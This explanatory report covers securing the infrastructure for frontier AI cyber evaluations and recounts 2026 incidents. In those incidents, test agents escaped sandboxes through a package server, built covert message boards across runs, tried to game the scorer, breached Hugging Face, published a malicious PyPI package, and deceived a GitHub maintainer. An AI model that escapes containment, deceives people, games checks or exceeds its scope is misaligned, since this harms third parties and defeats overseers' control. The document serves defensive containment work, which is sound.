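# Security controls for the infrastructure used in frontier AI evaluations

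## What is evaluation infrastructure, and why does it need its own controls?

Evaluation infrastructure is the equipment a developer uses to test an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run tests before a release to learn what a new model can do and what protections it will need. Some tests are questions and answers, which require little more than a way to send text and grade the reply. Others test agents, which are models that run commands, write programs and work toward a goal over hundreds of steps. An agent needs a computer to work on, and in a test of hacking skill it also needs something to attack. The machines, networks, software and credentials used for this make up the evaluation environment. Any part that someone other than the developer builds, hosts or runs is called delegated infrastructure.

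The security of these environments became a public issue in 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, at an Anthropic supplier and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorized action against outside systems. An AISI overview from the same year divides evaluation infrastructure into five layers: the framework that poses and scores the tests, the isolation around them, the gateway through which researchers call companies' models, the platform researchers work on, and the large computers that host openly available models. The first three matter most here because an agent's actions pass through them.

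### One run from start to finish

Evaluators usually test hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them, the model receives a fictional scenario and is told that another machine on the network holds a piece of secret information, the flag. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it finds. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) notes that the format is practical because a program can score it by checking whether the agent submitted the right flag.

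A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It starts in the harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools and carries out its actions. AISI publishes a popular harness framework called Inspect. Its guide includes a minimal capture-the-flag task in about twenty lines of code, which specify a file of challenges, an instruction to find the flag, a tool for typing commands, a limit of three attempts, a scorer and a sandbox.

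The model runs elsewhere, and the harness reaches it through an API, a connection between programs. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the harness sends the command into the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The harness then returns the output to the model, which reasons about it and requests the next command. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) gives security as a reason for keeping the harness outside the sandbox, because nothing should happen in the sandbox unless the harness starts it. AISI also said the weak point of this design is that an agent might craft output that attacks the harness.

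The boundary between harness and sandbox is easy to misjudge. According to *Sandboxing* in AISI's Inspect documentation, a tool's code runs in the harness's process, and only the work it explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller environment for 100 tasks. In each task, the agent compares a vulnerable program with its repaired version and attacks the vulnerable one. The agent works in two containers, which are walled-off compartments within one computer's operating system. One holds the old software that the target program needs, and the other holds modern tools for taking programs apart. A third container is the target machine, or "victim". It runs the vulnerable program under an account with few rights and holds a flag that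 is new for every instance and readable only with administrator rights. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities, adds a controller server through which the agent can reset the target to a clean state and try again.

Agents often need software that was not installed beforehand, and getting it connects the environment to the outside world. In CyberBinGym, all external traffic goes through a proxy, a relay that allows connections only to listed destinations: the model APIs, the public registry of Python packages (PyPI) and the official Ubuntu and Debian software collections. OpenAI's containers instead fetched packages from an internal package server to avoid contacting public registries directly, according to the company's technical report on its July 2026 incident.

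Both routes involve credentials. The harness needs a key for the model's API, and the agent may need a login for the package server. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep API keys out of the environment. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one package-server login.

Finally, the agent submits a flag, and the scorer compares it with the real one. A match does not prove that the agent did the task, because an agent can obtain a flag in other ways. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that an agent can use the same skills against the environment that grades it as it uses against the target. They read trajectories (the full sequence of a run's reasoning, actions and results) by hand and reject any flag that came from direct access to the environment. Wang and colleagues give the trajectory to a second AI agent, which judges whether the attack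 used the intended vulnerability.

Such checks depend on complete logs, and the logs are long. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 375 model calls per task. At that rate, one pass through the benchmark takes about 337,000 calls.

Almost every part of this chain can belong to someone other than the developer:

| Part | Job in the run | Possible owners |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasons and requests actions | The developer; outside testers usually reach it through the API |
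| Harness | Poses the task, carries out actions | The developer or a supplier |
| Sandbox | Contains the agent's commands | The developer, a supplier or a cloud company |
| Target machine | Holds the flag | The developer, a supplier or the academic group that wrote the test |
| Package server | Delivers software | The developer or a supplier, often running another company's product |
| Credentials | Open the API and the package server | Whoever runs the service in question |
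| Scorer | Checks the flag and how the agent got it | Whoever wrote or runs the test |
| Logs | Record the trajectory and network traffic | Whoever runs the harness and the network |

Irregular, which tests unreleased models for leading developers, supplies whole simulated company networks along with the scenario and the objective. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as at least thousands of simulations across several models, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has tested models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in one supplier's setup can affect several developers at once. Evaluations may also depend on commercial cloud hosts, since Inspect can run its sandboxes there.

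In 2024 AISI suggested that developers guarantee not to log its tests, to protect the integrity of the evaluations. The tester may then hold the only record of what the model did. Divided ownership also means that developers and testers have many details to negotiate. OpenAI (2026) lists scope, internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions among the points it has to settle with outside testers.

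### Why developers switch the safeguards off

A released model comes with cyber safeguards, mainly classifiers that scan requests and answers and block high-risk hacking work such as writing malware. Developers usually turn these safeguards off for capability tests. If a classifier stops an attack halfway, the tester can't see how far the model would have got, and the developer needs to know that to decide how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI gives this reason for running ExploitGym without its production classifiers, and the main experiments for both academic benchmarks above were also run with safeguards disabled.

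Testers remove different amounts of protection. AISI has asked developers for the ability to turn safeguards off and for "helpful only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In the tests Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the classifiers were off but the models kept their safety training. AISI also gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests because, as its *Incident Report* explains, a capable human attacker would have it. Irregular similarly argues that scenarios lose realism without controlled internet access.

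After its incident, OpenAI tried to measure how much protection is lost in this way. It counted how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its assigned task, first with the light, generic instructions common in research and then with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the rate to less than one percent of the original. This is an early figure from the company that sells Codex, but it suggests that testers give up more protection than they need to. A hacking test can't work with a classifier that blocks hacking, but it can still include an instruction to stay within the assigned network.

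With the classifiers off, only the model's own training and the environment limit the agent's effect on the outside world. Evaluators can't rely heavily on the training of a model whose behavior they are still studying, so the environment is the main barrier. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### From the burglar to the insider

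A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what abilities, and why. In this field's older threat model, an outsider breaks in to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), confidential test data, or knowledge of how to strip a model of its safeguards. The precautions AISI described in 2024 fit this threat model. It commissioned simulated break-ins, gave code names to companies and test exercises, and restricted information to staff who needed it.

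In the newer threat model, the capable actor is the model under test, which is already inside the infrastructure. In August 2025, AISI still said its main concern about agents was accidental damage to infrastructure, though it was also researching defenses against models that might attack their sandboxes. A year later, it described a shift in risk toward capable agents that act beyond their authorized scope in research settings. Theft of model weights remains a danger, and Anthropic now lists it alongside its own models hacking their way out of its systems and outsiders using AI models to break in.

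Benchmark results support taking the newer threat model seriously. In ExploitGym, with standard software defenses switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities into working attacks, with two hours for each. GPT-5.5 managed 120, including 22 attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the kernel tasks, the agent had to break out of a sandbox to reach the flag. Stronger defenses lowered the success rates, but not to zero. AISI warns users of Inspect not to rely on a restricted account inside a container, since a capable model may gain administrator rights there.

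An insider of this kind can cause harm without ill will. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own incidents were pursuing goals of their own; they were trying to finish the exercise. In a separate engineering article, Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Ordinary security tools work poorly against such an actor. Controls against intruders focus on incoming traffic, but here the danger lies in outgoing traffic (egress). Detection is also harder because the agent's assigned work is breaking into machines. Irregular reports that existing monitoring products therefore raise alarms over most of the agent's legitimate activity. The people at risk may also have no connection with the test. Irregular adds that most security systems protect the organization that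 installs them, and that few tools exist to protect third parties from a skilled automated insider.

A cyber range, a simulated network for attack practice, can be dangerous even when all its data is invented. It contains a skilled attacker with a set of tools and an instruction to break into a company. If the range has a route to the internet, that attacker can harm people outside the test. The older threat model would give the range only light protection, because a thief would find nothing but the records of a fictional company.

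An evaluation's fictional scenario can point the agent to a real target, because an invented company name may match a real web domain. Checking for matches at the design stage does not permanently prevent this, because, as Irregular notes, people register new domains all the time. The agent also cannot easily tell whether a target is real. Anthropic points out that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a target that looks real could still be part of the exercise.

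### Defense in depth, least privilege and transitive paths

Defense in depth means using several independent controls, so that the failure of one does not cause a breach. The controls must be independent because two locks that open with the same key protect a house little better than one. Anthropic concedes that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Such a layer can depend on one line of text. When Inspect writes the settings for a sandbox built with Docker, a common container program, it cuts off the network. A custom settings file replaces Inspect's version entirely, and AISI warns that Docker then allows outbound internet access by default unless the user adds back the line that blocks it.

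Least privilege means giving each account or program only the access its task needs. A hotel key card, for example, opens the guest's own room and perhaps the gym, and stops working at checkout. The CyberBinGym target follows this principle because the program under attack runs under an account that cannot read the flag. A package-server login shared by many agents conflicts with this principle because it needs enough rights for the most demanding task, and every other agent gets those rights too. Investigators will also struggle to tell afterwards which agent used them.

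A transitive path is an indirect route out of an environment through a service that the environment may use. For example, a package server provides such a route if it has a connection that the sandbox lacks and retrieves files on request. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when workloads can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead further out. A short list of approved destinations reduces the problem without removing it, because each destination has its own functions that an agent could use. PyPI, for instance, lets the public upload packages as well as download them, so whoever approves it for a sandbox has to decide whether the agent may do both.

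## What went wrong in the evaluation incidents of 2026?

The attacks on outside systems happened between January and July 2026, and the boundary failed in a different way at each of the three organizations. OpenAI's agents broke out through a package server. At Irregular, Anthropic's supplier, the environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet but did not foresee what they would do there. The harm ranged from an intrusion into the production systems that serve a company's users to failed attempts to deceive software developers.

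### OpenAI: out through the package server

OpenAI gave each run its own container and set the container's network access separately. It intended some runs to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache that enforced the company's rules. The internal package server ran JFrog's Artifactory. A sandbox could reach the internet through this server, as well as the other sandboxes that shared it.

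Agents found both paths during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI reports that on May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it could not reach. It tried server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server fetch something for the attacker. The attempt failed but left a file on the package server. On May 12 another agent, which needed a protein database file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared login let them do this without hacking. By May 26, agents had used a forged request to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

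On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation began a deeper compromise, using a flaw in how the server renewed logins to give themselves administrator rights. They then ran their own commands on the server for about a week, until their heavy use made it unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took that installation offline, removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and told JFrog about the flaw. The incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 with agents still connected to an Artifactory server.

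A day later, agents had a new message board. It required only permission to install packages, which they all needed for their work. The main outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the period from July 7 to 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. METR counts about 1,200 that used the board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

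These figures are estimates, because the data OpenAI supplied missed a small part of the activity and METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The figure of 700 counts participants in a joint effort, not separate break-ins. OpenAI traces the main confirmed chain of intrusions to one instance of an unreleased research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The model's training overlapped with the weeks when agents already had a message board and a way onto the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating a method the research model had used.

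Many of the agents on the board had tasks with no valid solution. Within hours they worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper (Wang et al.) and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. The paper describes such a check, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented it. The agents therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the rest could learn from the result.

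METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. If METR is right, keeping answer keys off public websites would not have removed the motive.

Agents first reached a public web page on July 8. The next day, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked this direct connection, but the agent then exploited flaws in the package server and reached the internet through it.

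On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return confidential files, including production credentials. Later that day agents used another flaw in how the servers processed datasets to run commands on them. In less than 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. On July 13 they reached private source code and proposed a change to it, which never went into use.

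Agents ran code on 41 of the production processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also copied private test data and placed encrypted pieces of it in a public dataset. Other parties had smaller losses. Agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a customer's account on an unnamed storage platform, and they took over a test application on the cloud service Modal to use as a relay. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents.

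The incidents also affected OpenAI's research systems. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again. They gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and set up connections that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

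### Irregular: a connection that should have been closed

Because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, the machines that Anthropic's models worked from had live internet access, although the prompt said they had none. The models therefore did not have to break out of their environment to reach the internet. The prompt also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic counts four incidents over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the three incidents it reported first, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

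In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this case last and has studied it least, but does not consider it more severe than the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

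Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's files to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used the scanner's credentials to get into that company's database.

An internal research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet. It broke into one company's application and stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

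Anthropic at first explained most of this by saying that the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, and so mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. The company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not act as its developers intend. The July account already contained evidence that fit this explanation poorly. Opus 4.7 had recognized in all four runs that its target was real, and none of the runs stopped for that reason.

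In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. To test this, its researchers reran the model from particular points in the trajectories after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run.

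Anthropic now describes two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The mix differed between models. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. The model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had seemed encouraging because it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the repeated runs, and Anthropic says the original outcome may have been luck.

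After the revision, Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection made the harm possible, but whether the models noticed and stopped depended on their reasoning. The false statement in the prompt probably made that reasoning worse, since it gave each model an easy way to dismiss what it saw.

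### AISI: internet access by design

AISI's agents got online through internet access that staff had deliberately left open, partly so that agents could download tools. From July 25 to 28, 2026, the staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents ran in virtual machines separate from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

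In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, not separate attacks.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

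Agents in separate runs cooperated here, as they had at OpenAI. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The agents at OpenAI had coordinated through an internal server that the company could shut down, whereas AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what these agents had left behind.

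The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though its technical report qualifies this with "to the best of our knowledge" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But AISI also writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

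AISI had not told the agents to avoid such conduct, an instruction earlier models had not seemed to need. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but AISI points out that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

The institute then examined how far the model itself was at fault. When a trajectory grows too long for the model to hold at once, the harness writes a summary of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether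 it was in scope.

With about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25, a far larger effect than the evidence had.

The model's arguments were often poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as proof of a staged environment, as in the PyPI incident. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The two groups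 discussed their results during the work, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models behave the same way, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

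The low figures for newer Anthropic models may not reflect progress, because these models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results.

Rates were higher in Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Those two models had rates of 1 percent or less in a different scenario. Because the result depends so much on the scenario, a developer could not use either rate to decide that a new model needs less containment.

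### Why the remedies differ

| Case | Intended boundary | Actual path out | Missing control | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access; software from an internal package server; no contact between agents | Flaws in the package server, which could reach the internet and which agents shared | Package supply with no outside connection and no space that agents could share | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production processes; credentials and private data taken; four private code repositories downloaded; OpenAI's research systems compromised |
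| Irregular | No internet access, as the prompt stated | A direct connection, open through a misconfiguration | A test of the real connections before the run; a stated scope | Four incidents at real organizations, including stolen credentials, deleted records and a malicious package that ran on 15 systems |
| AISI | Isolation from AISI's other systems, with the internet open | The permitted connection | Limits on what agents could do online; monitoring built for the evaluation | Malicious code and fake identities aimed at real people; no resulting real-world harm found |

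A control that would have prevented one of these incidents might not have prevented another. For example, if each organization had tested before the first run whether a sandbox could connect to the internet, Irregular would have found the problem. OpenAI's environment would probably have passed the test, because its controls blocked the direct connection that an agent attempted on July 9. At AISI, the test would only have confirmed that the internet access staff had requested was working.

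The fix for OpenAI's package server also has little bearing on the other cases. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a move to offline environments with several layers of isolation. Repairing individual flaws had already proved inadequate. On July 5 and 6 the company closed the holes it knew of, but agents were using new ones by July 9. Irregular's and AISI's agents got online without relying on a flaw in an intermediate service, so even a perfectly secure package server would not have stopped them.

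Some of AISI's tests need an internet connection. GitHub, like PyPI, lets users do more than download files, so AISI needs controls that distinguish between uses of the same connection, and a person or system to monitor the run. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations.

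An organization can have more than one of these problems. OpenAI's main incident was of a different kind from AISI's, but OpenAI also had a failure of the same kind. On May 26, agents misused a permitted connection, the central web cache. They found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents with models from Meta and Google, so these three cases are unlikely to cover every way agents can get out.

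Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy and would have been worthwhile in all three places, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Opus 4.7 responded well to signs that it lacked authorization, and an explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in most simulated attempts. At OpenAI, however, METR found agents that recognized the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined it anyway.

Better model training would also help all three organizations, but the environment remains the main barrier. Even when presenting its alignment work, AISI (2026) wrote that an environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI therefore has to remove indirect connections. Anthropic has to confirm that a supplier's supposedly closed connection is closed, and in September it said it had set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. When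 a test needs the internet, AISI has to decide which sites an agent may reach and what it may do on them.

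## How can an evaluation environment be sealed off?

Sealing an evaluation environment means limiting the agent to the machines and data its task needs. Engineers do this in layers. They isolate the computer the agent works on, restrict the network outside it, and then secure whatever several runs share, such as logins and package servers. The incidents of 2026 tested most of these layers, and OpenAI's agents got past several in a row.

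### The wall around the agent's computer

The innermost barrier is either a container or a virtual machine. A container gives the agent its own files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share that machine's kernel. If an agent finds a flaw in the kernel, it can escape its container and take over the machine, including every other container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real one, it needs another flaw in the program that simulates the hardware, which usually offers much less to attack.

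OpenAI's agents exploited this weakness of containers on July 19. According to OpenAI, the agents noticed that the machine under their container ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted an existing attack on it, took full control of the machine and moved on to connected machines. Faster patching would have fixed that flaw, but it can't fix unreported ones. From July 20, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research system to run in a micro VM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly enough for each run to have its own.

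Virtual machines have flaws as well. OpenAI has since used its models to red-team its own systems (attack them to find weaknesses), and in October it listed escapes from hardened virtual machines among the results. A virtual machine also doesn't stop attacks over connections that the evaluators have allowed. At AISI, the agents never left their virtual machines but attacked outsiders over the internet connection that staff had given them.

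Agents can also learn a lot without leaving the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators should not assume that an agent doesn't know where it is, since an agent that knows whose machine it is on can better guess what else is connected to it.

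### Network rules inside and outside the sandbox

The next layer controls outgoing traffic. Under a "deny by default" rule, the network blocks every outgoing connection except those somebody has approved. The main benefit is that a forgotten setting stops an agent from downloading something it needs, and a researcher soon complains. On a network that is open by default, the same mistake leaves a way out that may go unnoticed because everything works. Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of a security drive that began in April 2026. Irregular's environment, where Anthropic's models got online, was outside those clusters.

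If the sandbox's own operating system enforces the rule, an agent that gains administrator rights there can switch it off. Engineers therefore add another control outside the sandbox, such as a firewall on the surrounding network that the sandbox has no account on. At OpenAI on July 9, an outer control of this kind stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet after it had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox.

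An outer firewall stops working once an agent gains permission to reconfigure it. The connections that agents set up in OpenAI's cloud on July 19 were load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. The agents could create them because they had gained access to credentials for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets and cloud identities. No one had given the agents these credentials, but they could reach them through a machine they were able to take over. The credentials for the account that controls a firewall therefore need to stay outside the cluster behind it. OpenAI now reports having controls meant to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has compromised, from changing its own network boundary.

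### Keeping runs apart

Agents without internet access may still be able to reach each other. Evaluators can reduce this risk by issuing separate credentials for each run that grant only the access the run needs and expire when it ends. This limits what a stolen credential can be used for, and for how long.

Separate logins would probably not have prevented the June break-in at OpenAI. The flaw in the package server turned an ordinary login into an administrator's, and an agent could have exploited it with its own login. Removing the shared login did not stop the agents from communicating either, and by July 8 they had a new message board.

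The new board shows how hard it is to remove all writable storage that runs share. Agents had earlier left notes as files on the package server, and this time they wrote them into folder names. Almost any service can carry messages between runs if it stores something from one run's request and shows it to another. In OpenAI's example, an agent writes text into a web address, and the text later appears on a shared index page. A filter designed for one method, such as notes in files or odd web addresses, would miss others.

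A more dependable remedy is to give each run its own copy of the service and delete the copy afterwards. Deletion matters because stored data can pass between runs that are days apart. On July 19, for example, agents used key material left over from earlier runs. The problem was widespread on OpenAI's server by then, and responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's red-teaming agents later also found ways to communicate across isolated tasks.

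Shared storage also lets one agent tamper with another's run, or with the test. In an attempt that began on July 9, an agent tricked the package server into storing an altered copy of a benchmark's target machine under a trusted name. If OpenAI's system had started a target from that copy, it would have run the agent's code, and the agent could have earned a false test score by completing its task without attacking the target. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the altered copy.

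The key to the model's own API needs separate treatment because the run needs it. An agent that holds the key could start more copies of the model outside the harness, where no one records or limits what they do. Anthropic advises keeping the key outside the environment, which evaluators can do with a relay that adds the key to each request after it leaves the sandbox. The agent then can't steal the key, but it could still send its own requests through the relay, so the relay needs limits on what it forwards. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in AISI's Inspect, the agent's machine needs no connection to the API.

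### The package server as a graph

Supporting services are the hardest part to seal because their purpose is to connect things. It helps to draw the environment as a graph, with a point for each machine and an arrow wherever one machine can send requests to another. The simplest version of OpenAI's problem has two arrows:

sandbox → package server → internet

The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, but it can connect to the package server, which has internet access. The server is meant to fetch only packages, but a flaw in it can let an agent use it to fetch anything from the internet.

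A second sandbox on the same server adds another path. If an agent in sandbox A can leave something on the server and an agent in sandbox B can read it, the two are in contact. Evaluators can cut these paths in several places:

| Change | What it closes | What stays open | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the link from sandbox to package server | The route to the internet and the contact between runs | Nothing through this server | Agents can't install software during a run, so staff have to guess beforehand what they will need |
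| Remove the link from package server to internet | The route to the internet | Contact between runs; attacks on other machines that the server can reach | Agents can install only what staff have copied in, and new versions arrive late |
| Keep both links and filter the requests | Misuse that staff know about | Any unknown flaw in the filter or the server | Very little |
| Give each run a private package server with no internet link | The route to the internet and the contact between runs | Flaws in the machine that hosts the private servers | Storage space and start-up time, plus the same limits on what agents can install |

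Cutting the link between the package server and the internet blocks the agents' way out, with moderate drawbacks. Agents can still install tools, so the test resembles the work of an attacker who picks tools along the way. Cutting the link between the sandbox and the server isolates agents further, but it may make a model look weaker than it is, because the agent has to build any tool that staff did not foresee or go without it. OpenAI tried filtering in early July, which preserved the most convenience but worked for only days.

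Real paths can be longer than two steps. After OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, they sent some requests through a chain of public services, including one that takes screenshots of websites, and read the answers from the screenshots. A screenshot service can load much of the web on an agent's behalf, though someone who approves it for a sandbox may think of it as a single destination. To trace such paths fully, an evaluator would need to know what every approved service can reach, and outside companies don't publish that information.

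The graph can also change during a run. The July 19 load balancers, for example, were arrows that agents added. An evaluator who checks the graph only when designing the environment would miss them.

### What happens over many runs

Even a small risk of escape in each run can become a large risk over a whole test program. If each run independently has a chance p of ending in an escape, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

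If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of escape, a program of 141,006 runs would have about a 76 percent chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.99999^141,006). That number of runs is realistic, given that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks alone. To get the program's overall chance below 1 percent, the developer would need to reduce the chance per run to about 1 in 14 million.

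No one has measured how likely an agent is to escape from an evaluation environment. The closest measured figure comes from the AISI test, where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. Those agents did not break out of anything, so the figure only indicates how often agents misbehaved when internet access was open. If agents tried to escape from a closed sandbox equally often, the sandbox would have to stop all but about 1 in 8,200 attempts to reach the assumed escape rate of 1 in 100,000.

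The formula also assumes that runs are identical and independent, but they are not. OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board, so a long run carries more risk than a short one. Runs that share a server or configuration also tend to fail together, because a flaw like the open connection at Irregular is present in every run that uses the same setup. For a given average failure rate, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one failure but increases the number of runs involved when failures occur. At OpenAI, for example, agents passed what they found to hundreds of others.

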